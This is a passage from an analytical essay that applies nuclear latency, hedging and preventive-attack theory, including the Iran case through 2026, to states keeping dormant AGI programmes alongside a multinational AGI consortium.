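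The studies also treated active weapons programmes differently. Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted for them but still estimated one average effect of latency for states with and without a programme. Fuhrmann later estimated the effects separately. The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose that latency improves relations by 10 per cent for states without a programme and worsens them by 20 per cent for states with one. If two-thirds of latent states have no programme, the average effect is zero. A study with a different mix of states could find an overall benefit or harm even if both effects stayed the same.

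Causation is the hardest problem for all of these studies. Many latent states are rich American allies, and rivals may leave them alone because of the alliance. Statistical controls can reduce this bias, but they cannot separate latency from everything else that makes such countries safe. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) identifies Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as the countries best placed to use latent deterrence, but all three are American allies, so if rivals leave them alone, it will be difficult to tell how much their latency contributed.

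The conditional theory fits the evidence better than a claim that latency always works or never does. But no independent study has tested it in comparable detail, and planners should not treat the 8 to 12 per cent improvement as a measure of protection from attack.

### What a state could threaten with AGI

Nobody appears to have applied this theory to AGI. When an audience member asked Fuhrmann about AI in 2024, he discussed how it might expose existing nuclear forces to attack, not whether unbuilt AI could deter anyone.

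The closest equivalent to deterrence by proliferation would be a threat to restart AGI development if the consortium mistreated the state, for example by cutting it off from essential AI services. The punishment would be a new AGI developer, which might hurt the consortium more than a new nuclear power hurts existing ones. A tenth nuclear-armed state would not end the current system, but a rival developer would end the consortium's monopoly, and other states might follow its example.

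How much an unauthorised project mattered would depend on the consortium's purpose. *Multinational AGI Consortium* proposes a monopoly largely to prevent dangerous development elsewhere, so any such project would be a serious loss. A consortium that mainly wanted commercial or military advantage might care little about a weak competitor.

For the threat to work, the state would also have to assure the consortium that it would stay dormant if left alone. In the nuclear case, both sides can usually identify the status quo, such as an uncrossed border or a rival without a bomb. But the consortium's AI systems would keep improving, so the state could feel less secure every year even if the consortium did nothing to it. An agreement would have to specify which actions would justify a restart, because otherwise the consortium could not know how to avoid one.

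It is also hard to find an AI equivalent of a known enrichment plant. Companies own large computing clusters for ordinary business reasons, so the consortium might take no more notice of them than foreign governments took of Belgium in the 1980s. Spending on a standing team that rehearsed very large training runs, or on a public reserve of chips with no commercial customer, would show resolve more clearly. It would also look more like preparation for a breach, which would weaken the evidence of restraint.

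### A threat that endangers the state making it

A state that builds a nuclear bomb risks an accident, but most of the bomb's danger falls on others unless the state uses it. A hurried AGI project could endanger the state's own population before the state had used the system against anyone. If the consortium exists because governments think AGI could escape human control, a state that threatens to build it carelessly is threatening to put itself at risk along with everyone else.

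A simple calculation shows when such a threat might be credible. The state gains from a restart if

G − C > r × L

where G is the value to the state of having its own AGI, C is the cost of sanctions and of the project itself, r is the added probability of a disaster, and L is the loss the state would suffer in one. Suppose that G is 100, C is 20 and L is 1,000, in arbitrary units. The threat is then credible only if the state puts the added risk below 8 per cent. If the state faced domination by the consortium, G might be 500, and it would accept a risk of up to 48 per cent. High stakes would therefore make the threat more credible, much as they do in Fuhrmann's theory, but a dispute over the division of profits would probably not be enough.

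These numbers are invented, and governments would disagree most about r. A government that had joined the consortium because it thought unauthorised AGI had a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe would struggle to make the first threat believable. A government that had always considered the danger exaggerated would find this easier, so a cautious government might gain by pretending to be reckless.

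But only the added risk counts. If a state thought the consortium's own project was likely to end in disaster, a second project might seem to add little danger, or even to reduce it if the state trusted its own engineers more. The threat would also be more credible if the state could restart safely, for instance by reloading an old model whose behaviour it knew well. However, a safer restart would frighten the consortium less, unless the consortium feared competition in its own right.

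Cold War strategists faced a related problem, since nuclear retaliation against another nuclear power could be suicidal and the threat was therefore hard to believe. Under the theory of brinkmanship, a leader could make the threat more believable by giving up some control, for example by putting forces on alert and letting local commanders decide whether to fire. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* notes that even a threat that is unlikely to be carried out may deter if the harm would be great enough.

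A state with a dormant AI programme could commit to restarting it automatically after a defined event. The triggers that Ward-Jackson and McBride propose for Europe's plan would have some of this effect, although they concern a lawful response to lost access. An automatic restart would be more credible than one that needed a frightened cabinet's approval. It would also be more dangerous, since a service failure or a mistaken report could trigger it. For an unsafe AGI project, the added credibility seems unlikely to justify that risk.

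### Whether a late starter could hurt anyone

The state's equivalent of a delayed attack would be to restart its AI programme, build a capable system and use it against the consortium's members. That system might find weaknesses in their computer networks or help design weapons. But the state would start behind, and the consortium could use its more advanced systems to strengthen its defences while the state trained its own.

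One nuclear bomb that gets through can destroy a city, even if the opponent has a much larger arsenal. The harm from AI would depend more on what the opponent had. A system as good as the best of 2025 might be useless against networks that the consortium's newer systems had repaired, but it might still help someone make a pathogen if defences against disease had not improved as fast. A late starter could also cause an accident without matching the consortium. Its threat would be strongest where it could do harm without beating the consortium's systems, but those harms are also the most likely to reach its own people.

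The time needed to build a system would weaken a threat of attack even further. In the earlier example without efficiency gains, a state with 100,000 chips needed 145 days for training alone. That might be fast enough in a long dispute over access or territory, but not if the consortium could disable the state's data centres in the first week. A former leader that had kept its model weights might be able to respond within days, though with an older system. Most other states could respond only if the crisis lasted long enough for them to finish building theirs.

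A state far behind the frontier may therefore find it more useful to threaten to acquire a capability than to threaten to use it. It needs only to convince the consortium that another project would be hard to police, encourage imitators or risk accidents. A state close to the frontier could also threaten later use, and its threat would be harder to dismiss.

### A system that might already exist

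Doubt about whether a country has kept a hidden capability would arise more easily in AI than with nuclear weapons, because a trained model is easier to hide than plutonium. Rivals of a former AI leader might hold back for fear that it had kept a model it could use at short notice.

The fear would have limits, because a stored model from before the ban would be out of date and running it at scale would still require chips. The consortium could estimate what a hidden model could do by testing similar old ones. That estimate would be much less reliable if the state might have trained a new model in secret.

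Fuhrmann expects restraint to reduce doubt, since a state that opens its nuclear sites can convince rivals that it has no bomb. In AI, a government could delete its models, admit inspectors and still be unable to prove that no copy survived. The remaining doubt might provide some deterrence, even if the government didn't seek it. But the government would also attract suspicion it could not remove, and its promise not to acquire AGI would mean little to a rival that believed the government already had it. The consortium could reduce that problem by inspecting the chips needed to run a hidden model, as well as searching for the model itself.

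## What a hedging state can bargain for

Some latent states have wanted to make an opponent act, not just deter it from acting. Political scientists call this compellence, in which a state demands a change and threatens to impose a penalty until the other state complies. In the 1960s, Japan wanted the United States to return Okinawa, which American forces had held since 1945. *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe's 2015 doctoral dissertation, describes how Prime Minister Sato, who introduced the three non-nuclear principles, linked Okinawa to Japan's nuclear future in private talks with American officials.

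### Threats and promises

A state that bargains with its latency has to convince its opponent that it will build the bomb if its demands are refused and that it won't if they are met. As its capacity grows, the threat becomes easier to believe, but the promise becomes harder to believe. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) gives three reasons why the promise loses credibility. As a programme matures, changing course becomes harder domestically, powerful groups gain control over parts of the programme, and the state may lose more by giving it up than it would gain from a deal. In an NPS Foundation interview (*Tristan Volpe, PhD*), Volpe compares the resulting leverage to an upside-down U, which rises and then falls as capacity grows.

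In his account, a state's bargaining power peaks when it is nearly able to make enough fissile material for a bomb. At that point it has tested the technology in a pilot plant and is building a larger one, but has not begun large-scale production. A state with less capacity is easy to ignore or obstruct, while one with much more struggles to show that it would stop.

Volpe gives no formula, but invented numbers can illustrate how a deal's value rises and then falls as latency increases. Suppose another government would lose 40, in arbitrary units, if a state built the bomb. The most it should concede is 40 multiplied by the amount a deal would reduce the probability of that happening. If a state with little latency has a 20 per cent chance of building the bomb without a deal and a 5 per cent chance with one, the deal is worth 6. For a state with moderate latency, the chances might be 70 and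 20 per cent, which makes a deal worth 20. For a very advanced state, they might be 95 and 70 per cent, which makes a deal worth 10.

### What states asked for and got

Volpe lists 19 attempts at this kind of bargaining between 1956 and 2015. He counts a state only if it tied an open or implied threat to a clear demand. By his count, six attempts succeeded, two partly succeeded and eleven failed. The table covers nine of the 19.

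| State and years | Capacity at the time | What it wanted | Volpe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1957–60 | Unable to make fissile material | Firmer defence commitments, return of islands | Failure |
| Japan, 1964–70 | Successful separation experiments | Return of Okinawa | Success |
| West Germany, 1961–63 | Low | A stronger place in NATO, Soviet concessions on reunification | Failure |
| West Germany, 1966–69 | About to start enrichment | Concessions for signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Success |
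| South Korea, 1974–75 | Contracts for plants, none built | Continued presence of American troops | Failure |
| North Korea, 1991–94 | Large reprocessing plant complete or nearly so | Energy aid and political concessions | Success |
| North Korea, 2002–08 | Well past the middle range | A similar package | Failure |
| Iran, 2003–05 | Centrifuge tests, large plant under construction | Security guarantees and protection from attack | Partial success |
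| Iran, 2013–15 | Two to three months from material for a bomb | Relief from sanctions | Success |

South Korea is the clearest example of a state that threatened too early, exposing itself to pressure before it had anything to trade. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) compares it with Japan and North Korea. South Korea ordered a reactor and a reprocessing plant from France when it feared that American troops would leave. The United States warned that going ahead with the project would put the whole security relationship in doubt, and South Korea cancelled the contract.

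Japan and West Germany were US allies with open civilian programmes, and their leaders mostly hinted that they might build nuclear weapons. North Korea and Iran began to bargain after other governments discovered their secret work. That difference affects what counts as a gain. The relief Iran obtained in 2015 was largely from sanctions that its nuclear programme had provoked, so a state that had never hedged would not have needed the deal.

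The evidence supports the lower edge of Volpe's range better than the upper one. States that could not yet make fissile material usually failed. Among the advanced states, North Korea failed in the 2000s, but it may have wanted the bomb more than anything on offer. Iran succeeded in 2015 although it was very close to having enough material for a bomb. Volpe argues that an advanced state can still reassure others if it makes large concessions at the start for modest rewards, and Iran did agree to give up about two-thirds of its centrifuges. Pakistan also fits his account poorly, because he codes its 1978–79 attempt as a failure even though it had enriched uranium in 1978 and seems to have met his technical test.

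The verdicts also depend on judgement. Volpe wrote in his dissertation that West Germany got only minor concessions from Washington, but he counts the episode as a success in his later book. The return of Okinawa was a larger concession, but Washington had other reasons to make it, including the strain that the occupation put on the alliance. With 19 cases, a few different verdicts would change the pattern.

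### South Korea's enrichment deal

Fifty years after South Korea cancelled the French contract, the United States was much more accommodating. President Trump met President Lee Jae Myung on 29 October 2025, and the White House published the agreed terms two weeks later. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025) reproduces them. The United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, and approves its plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. The support for enrichment and reprocessing is subject to American law and the two countries' existing nuclear agreement, so it does not amount to permission to open a plant.

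South Korean officials immediately offered reassurance. The national security adviser said that enrichment and reprocessing had purely economic purposes and nothing to do with a potential bomb (Financial News, *Wi Sung-lac*, 2025). On 3 December Lee disclosed that he and Trump had discussed a 50-50 joint enrichment project (Financial News, 2025). Joint ownership could make South Korea's promise easier to believe, since American partners would see much of the work. But progress was not obvious by July 2026, when the Korea Economic Institute (2026) wrote only that the terms had "seemed to open the door" to renewed discussion.

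It is unclear how much of this South Korea owed to latency. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* mentions an active debate in Seoul about the value of a national nuclear deterrent, which may have given Washington a reason to be generous. Volpe includes South Korea among the states that have used the threat of a bomb to win American concessions. But South Korea has done only laboratory work on enrichment and reprocessing, so its capability was below the range in which he expects threats to succeed. The same document covered tariffs, and Washington may have given its support in return for concessions on trade.

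An enrichment plant would be an odd reward for South Korea's restraint, because such rewards usually leave a state with less nuclear capacity, or at least no more. The plant would move South Korea into the range of capacity where Volpe thinks a state has the most leverage, and the country would presumably demand more for restraint next time.

### The price of not building

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) uses game theory to work out when a rival will make concessions to a state that could build nuclear weapons. In the model, the two bargain repeatedly. The state does not build if the rival could credibly attack first or if the weapons cost too much, so the rival has no need to make concessions in those cases. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions that match the value of the weapons programme, and the state accepts.

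An example, again with invented numbers, shows how latency raises the minimum offer a state should accept. Suppose a state would gain 30 from breakout but lose 12 in achieving it. Its net gain would be 18, so it should accept any offer worth at least that much. If latency cuts the loss to 4, the minimum rises to 26. A deal is possible as long as the other party would lose more than the minimum from breakout. A party that would lose 40 could agree to either amount, while one that would lose 22 would offer 18 but not 26.

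Both sides can gain because nobody spends the 12, or the 4, on building weapons. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post about an earlier version of the model, explains why neither side cheats. The other side keeps making concessions in every round because the hedging state would build weapons if they stopped. The hedging state doesn't build while it receives concessions because it would have to pay for weapons that would bring it little more than the concessions did.

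This gives a second reason, besides Volpe's, why a state can be too close to the bomb to bargain well. When building a weapon is almost free, the state offering concessions gains very little from a deal and may prefer to attack. Spaniel (2016) finds in *Bargaining Over the Bomb* that international efforts to make nuclear weapons more expensive often benefit both sides, including the state that might build them.

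The two accounts are consistent in the numerical examples. The state in the middle wants at least 18, and a payer who partly trusts it would give as much as 20. The advanced state wants at least 26, but the payer doubts its promise and would give no more than 10, so there is no deal.

Uncertainty about cost can also prevent an agreement. Suppose the payer would lose 40 if the state built, and believes there is a 10 per cent chance that building would cost the state 4 rather than 12. An offer of 26 would satisfy the state either way. An offer of 18 would fail one time in ten but would cost the payer only 20.2 on average, so the payer would do better to take the risk. In Spaniel's model, too, the payer's best offer may leave some chance that the state builds.

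### When the option loses value

A government offering concessions to a hedging state has less reason to keep its promise if it expects the state to lose the option to build. Spaniel identifies this as one of the main reasons deals fail. The government would like to promise future concessions, but both sides know it will stop making them once the state can no longer build.

Suppose the payer promises the 18 in six yearly instalments of 3. After three years it has paid 9 and owes 9. The state's specialists have left and its equipment has aged, raising the cost of breakout from 12 to 25. Breakout is now worth only 5 to the state, so the payer can replace the remaining 9 with an offer of 5. A state that foresaw this would expect at most 14 from the deal and prefer to break out at the start for 18.

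Dormant AI programmes would be especially exposed to this because their chips and skills could lose much of their value within a few years. The payer could offer more money at the beginning, but the state might then take it and restart. Letting the state maintain its capacity would give the payer a reason to keep paying, but it would also preserve the danger that the payer wanted to remove. A treaty that required rapid dismantling would shift the risk to the state, which could no longer enforce payment once it had dismantled everything.

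### What members could ask of a consortium

A consortium with the exclusive right to build AGI would be an obvious target for this kind of bargaining. Threats to proliferate work only against governments that strongly oppose proliferation, and the consortium would exist to prevent independent AGI development. Its members could ask for votes, shares of the profits, data centres on their territory or access to its models. No published study seems to have estimated the value of these concessions, but the Forethought draft gives enough detail to compare them.

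That draft allocates votes by ownership. The United States holds a majority of the equity, and the eight other founders share 15 per cent, or slightly under 2 per cent each on average. Another 10 per cent goes to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 per cent is for sale. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. A state would probably do better to ask for a founding seat than for one or two extra percentage points of equity, which would rarely change a decision. Any four of the nine founders could block major decisions, such as the release of model weights or the choice of goals for the AI.

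Access to models is valuable day to day, but it is the easiest benefit to withdraw. The consortium could cut it off within minutes if a member cheated, or once the member's dormant programme was too old to matter. Equity and votes are harder to take back. A state whose programme is losing value would therefore want permanent rights in exchange, while the consortium would want to offer benefits it could withdraw.

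Hosting a data centre gives a state jobs and tax revenue, but it also places valuable machines where the state could seize them. Like Washington's offer to South Korea, it would reward restraint with something that adds to the state's latency. The other founders' kill switches would reduce this danger.

Another benefit in the draft might keep its value better than any of these. If engineers can make it work, the consortium would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use them. A founder would keep its say over the weights even if its own chips were obsolete. A state worried that the payer would later break its word might value this more than a larger share of the profits.

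Forethought suggests that threats by other democracies might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up little and keep most of the control. That may be true if they ask for a small share of equity, but it is less convincing for demands that would limit American control, which are the ones that would give other members real protection.

### The middle of the range for AI

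Volpe finds that for seven decades the range of nuclear capability most favourable for bargaining has stayed near the ability to make fissile material, even though better centrifuges made enrichment easier. Large computing clusters are the closest AI equivalent. A state in the middle of the AI range might have engineers who have trained medium-sized models and a large data centre under construction, but no cluster ready for a frontier training run.

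In the earlier breakout example, a state without efficiency gains would need about 40,000 chips to repeat the 2025 training run in a year, or 20,000 to do it in two. A state in roughly that range would have a serious option, while others would still have time to negotiate. But the range would shift as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year and the state learned the new methods, 20,000 chips could do the run in about 27 days after three years. The state would have moved from the middle of the range to the top without buying anything, and the terms of its agreement would be out of date.

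If the state's threat depended on matching the consortium's newest models, its bargaining position with the same chips would weaken each year. A negotiator would therefore have to know which capability the consortium feared.

A former leader would begin near the advanced end, able to threaten a quick restart but unable to prove easily that it had deleted its model weights. On Volpe's reasoning, it should find it harder to win concessions for its restraint than a middle power that had never trained a frontier model. It might still do well in negotiations, because a consortium could hardly begin without the consent of the leading AI states. Those states could use refusal to join as leverage, without threatening to restart anything.

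### Making a promise of restraint believable

Civilian uses of nuclear technology help a hedging state by giving it an innocent explanation for its programme and lowering the risk of attack. AI has so many civilian uses that they could also make a state's promise of restraint less credible. Volpe told the NPS Foundation that states tend to keep AI capabilities secret and disguise them as peaceful, which makes it hard to tell whether civil investment is part of an arms race. He was discussing military competition, but a consortium would have the same difficulty checking a member's claim to be running only medical and commercial models.

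Inspection could supply some of the missing proof, depending on what inspectors can observe. A state could also give up something that a cheater would want to keep. It could send the specialists who carried out its largest training runs to work for the consortium, sell its newest chips, or let foreign technicians operate its biggest cluster. The last option is closest to South Korea's joint enrichment project. The state would keep a useful asset but find it much harder to use in secret.

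Domestic politics can strengthen or weaken such promises. Volpe argues that the survival of Japan's governing coalitions came to depend on the country remaining non-nuclear, which made Washington more confident that it would. A promise of restraint on AI might have less domestic support. Cloud companies would resist selling their chips, and a laboratory publicly funded to maintain a dormant programme would have strong reason to oppose ending the programme.

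### Rewards and the number of hedgers

If a consortium paid states for restraint, others might build up dormant programmes to collect payment. In 1975 the CIA predicted that more states would exploit a threshold position in this way, and Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, calls the prediction prescient. His own later list does not really support that, since such attempts continued but became less frequent. Eight began in the 18 years from 1956 to 1973, and eleven in the next 42 years.

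Volpe attributes the lull after 1974 to firmer alliances and to new export controls, which made the technology for enrichment and reprocessing plants harder to buy. He also notes that states rarely build such plants merely to have something to trade, because the plants are expensive and can provoke other governments. The few successes therefore did not lead many other states to try the same.

That restraint might be weaker for AI because commercial customers would pay for much of the hardware. If a state thought it had a one-in-three chance of a reward worth 18, its expected reward would be 6, and it would not spend 15 on a dormant programme for that reason alone. If customers covered 12 of the 15, spending the remaining 3 would look worthwhile. Controls on chip exports could raise the cost again, as nuclear export controls did, but they would have to cover machines with thousands of legitimate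 buyers.

Volpe advises Washington to pay a state to give up its nuclear ambitions before it reaches the range where its leverage is greatest. This makes sense for one state with a known enrichment project, but a consortium facing dozens of countries with data centres could easily end up paying governments that had never planned to restart an AI programme. In the example, a payment of 18 is reasonable if it prevents a loss of 40. If the payment encourages two more states to make the same demand, the total rises to 54.

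Forethought's treatment of non-members avoids much of this. Non-members that obey the rules share 10 per cent of the project, half of it divided equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, the equal half would give each less than 0.03 per cent of the project. The sums are small, but a country gets nothing extra for owning more chips, so it has no reason to buy them to earn a reward.

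The founding seats, by contrast, go to four countries because their place in the chip supply chain already gives them power over AI development. Other states would notice that capacity had brought influence, and might try to acquire capacity before the treaty was final. The consortium could reduce this incentive by allocating seats according to the capacity each state had on a date before negotiations began. It would then have to refuse later claims, even from states whose dormant programmes had become more threatening than the founders'.

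## When hedging provokes an attack

Latency can give rivals a reason to attack as well as a reason for caution. A government that expects a rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight now, while the rival is still weak. Political scientists call this a preventive attack. The standard example is an attack to stop a state from getting nuclear weapons, because even a small arsenal would quickly change what that state could threaten to do.

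### Suspicion and the decision to strike

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model a state deciding whether to arm and a rival that could attack first. If the rival can see the decision, there is no war. Its threat to strike is credible because it would rather fight than live with an armed opponent, so the state does not arm. If the rival cannot see the decision, the state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may strike on ambiguous evidence.

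In the model, the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. Effective attacks discourage real programmes, so a larger share of the remaining suspicious signs comes from innocent states. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after which American inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

A simple calculation, which is not taken from their paper, shows what would reassure or alarm an attacker. An attack pays if

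q × s × D > K

where q is the chance that the target will build the weapon if left alone, s is the chance that an attack would stop it, D is the damage the attacker would suffer from an armed rival, and K is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Suppose that q is 30 per cent, s is 50 per cent and D is 100, in arbitrary units. The attack is then worth 15. It doesn't pay if the target can inflict a cost of 40 in return, but it does if the target's defences have decayed and the cost is only 10. If inspections convince the attacker that q is only 5 per cent, the attack is worth 2.5 and does not pay even against a weak target.

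Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered attacking another's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when they had already fought the target, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies diverged. At least five campaigns went ahead in those years. The Allies attacked heavy-water production in German-occupied Norway. Iran struck Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, Israel struck it in 1981, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr, and the United States and its partners bombed Iraqi nuclear sites from 1991. All but the Israeli raid came during a war or its aftermath.

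The United States considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but attacked neither. When a strike did go ahead, its success was hard to judge. After Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq put much more effort into secret uranium enrichment, and inspectors learned the full extent of that work only after the 1991 war.

### Iran's hedge, 2018 to 2025

The 2015 nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran a year from a bomb's worth of material, began to fail when President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then exceeded them in steps. In April 2021, sabotage damaged equipment at its Natanz enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel and responded days later with a step that took it closer to a weapon. It began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent.

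*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) examines how Iran used this position after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Brewer, a former American counterproliferation official, finds that the position seemed to help Iran for about six months. Washington twice avoided formally censuring Iran at the IAEA because it feared that Iran would expand its programme and escalate in the region. Washington was also slow to retaliate against Iran-backed militias, which had attacked American forces more than 170 times by early February 2024. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said on television that the country had already achieved deterrence without a bomb.

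In April 2024 Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Damascus, and Iran launched more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel to retaliate, the Revolutionary Guard officer in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Israel then struck only some air-defence equipment near one of the sites. Iranian leaders may well have thought the threat had worked.

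Iran's position soon deteriorated. Israel killed the leadership of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. In October Israel destroyed Iran's best air-defence systems and much of its capacity to make missile fuel. Iranian officials made fewer public threats to build a bomb, although an attack had become more likely. Brewer infers that they had come to see such threats as inviting an attack.

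Iran also moved closer to a weapon in secret. Its scientists did computer modelling and other research that could shorten the time needed to build a bomb, and American and Israeli intelligence agencies noticed. By July 2024 the American agencies had dropped their standard statement that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device, though they still saw no sign that it had decided to build one. According to Brewer, the secret research became a key factor in Israel's decision to attack.

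In *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, a study for an Israeli security institute, Zimmt (2026) estimates that Iran was probably a few months from a first weapon on the eve of that attack. Israel struck on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear sites, weapons scientists and senior commanders. The United States then bombed the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz and tunnels at Isfahan. The 12-day war set the programme back significantly, but much of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs.

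### The war of 2026 and the programme now

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger campaign. Brewer describes its aims as toppling the Iranian government and destroying its conventional forces, and links the campaign to Iran's weakness, mass protests and fears that the country was rebuilding its military. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. A ceasefire followed in April, but talks in Pakistan failed, and by June the two sides were again exchanging strikes (ABC News, *Tehran says overnight US strikes render ceasefire 'meaningless'*, 2026).

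The conflict had not ended by early December. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* describes an American blockade of Iranian ports and continuing attacks on ships around the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the Gulf's oil. President Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government.

Nobody outside Iran can say how much of its nuclear programme is left. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (Business Times) reports that inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or of about 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had estimated that the 60 per cent stock could supply as many as ten bombs (*U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, Los Angeles Times, 2025). Inspectors have also never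 seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The bombing began on the day they were due to visit (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, 2026).

Accounts differ on whether Iran tried to rebuild after the 2025 war. Zimmt writes that it worked to restore some enrichment capacity at Fordow and sped up construction at another underground site, Pickaxe Mountain. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi said in autumn 2026 that there were no signs of attempts to repair or rebuild the bombed sites. Both could be right about Pickaxe Mountain if the construction there was new work, but their accounts of Fordow are harder to reconcile. Without inspections, outsiders must rely largely on satellite images and intelligence.

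Iranian politicians are openly debating whether to build the bomb. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei and a former defence minister, said in October 2025 that he would have supported building one in the 1990s had he known what was coming. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that members of parliament filed a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in September 2026. According to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, has also called for withdrawal. The Bulgarian site Vesti reported that the head of parliament's security committee said on 23 November that members could pass a withdrawal law urgently once the leadership decided.

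The leadership had not announced such a decision. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, reports that in late October the country's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said the nuclear doctrine was unchanged but Iran might not stay in the treaty after another war. Opponents of a bomb argue that nuclear-armed states still come under attack and that rushing to build one would bring new strikes. Zimmt acknowledges that some of these arguments may be cover for secret work. Some of the threats to leave the treaty may be intended for American negotiators.

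### Four explanations for Iran's failure

Brewer concludes that Iran's latency brought it more risk than benefit, and that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. He considers Iran a hard test for Fuhrmann's theory, because it seemed to meet all of the theory's conditions for success and still failed to deter an attack. But whether Iran showed enough restraint is open to dispute. If its secret research counts as a race for the bomb, the theory would have predicted trouble. Brewer concedes that at such an advanced stage, decision-makers may see little difference between a state keeping its options open and one about to build a bomb.

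The period of apparent success is not clear evidence that latency deters, either. Washington also held back in 2023 because it wanted to avoid a regional war and arrange a settlement between Israel and Saudi Arabia. Latent deterrence may have worked on a government that was already inclined to be cautious.

Iran's openness about its hedging may be partly to blame. Its officials boasted about their capability, and it built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent while inspectors watched. But Israel attacked more than a year after the loudest threats, when Iran had become quieter in public and was doing more in secret. This fits Debs and Monteiro's argument that the danger comes from what a rival suspects but can't verify. Boasting less would hardly have helped while the research continued and Israeli intelligence could see some of it.

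Shamkhani's explanation for the attack is that Iran stopped short of building a weapon. Supporters of this view point to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and has not suffered a comparable attack. But Iran would have had to survive the months between deciding to build a weapon and having one that worked. Abdolrasool Divsallar, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute whose lecture Zimmt summarises, lists what a state needs to get through this period. It must decide quickly, have conventional forces strong enough to buy time, accept the economic and diplomatic costs, have protective allies and no determined enemy nearby, and know what would provoke an attack. He finds that Iran met none of these conditions. Nuclear weapons might have made Iran safer, but trying to build them would probably have brought the strikes forward.

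The collapse of Iran's other defences explains the timing best. By October 2023 Iran could already have produced material for a bomb within weeks, yet Israel did not attack the programme until June 2025. In between, Iran lost most of the means to retaliate or to protect its sites. In the earlier calculation, K fell sharply while q was rising. Israel had also become more willing to take risks after the Hamas attack, and it had American consent, which the Biden administration had withheld when Israel considered hitting nuclear sites in October 2024.

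These changes came so close together that it is impossible to tell from one case how much each contributed. Most plausibly, the nuclear programme was the reason for the attack, Iran's weakness made it feasible, and Washington allowed it. Japan has far more fissile material than Iran ever had, but no rival has attacked it. Inspectors can account for Japan's material, and an ally protects the country.

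Iranian officials now describe control of the Strait of Hormuz as a better deterrent than latency, and Rezaei has called it more important than "dozens of atomic bombs". That control has certainly raised the cost of the war for others, but it may not be enough to prevent another attack. CBS News relays an Associated Press report that Israel's prime minister came close to ordering new strikes in late 2026 but stopped because he lacked American support. His office called the report false.

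### The case for mutual sabotage in AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply preventive logic to AI. They argue that a state close to building AI far beyond human ability could dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and that rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait for either outcome. The sabotage would start with covert interference and, if necessary, escalate to physical attacks on data centres. Because each great power would expect this from the others, none would make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks et al. call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

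Mutual sabotage differs from mutual assured destruction more than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas a state engaged in mutual sabotage would act against a capability before anyone had used it. That is much closer to Israel's position in 2025. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned the analogy and whether a policy of preventive sabotage would be stable.

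Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals who count chips and data centres might miss a breakthrough in methods, and that a government could mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence is still better than the alternatives. Their case is more persuasive for a huge project at a few known sites than for a dormant programme, which would consist mostly of ordinary data centres and engineers doing permitted work.

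Under a consortium, training above its threshold would be illegal for everyone else, so a large unauthorised run would be a clearer sign of a state's intentions than it is now. But a rival that feared a fast restart might attack while the programme was still dormant, when it could only guess at those intentions.

### Data centres as targets

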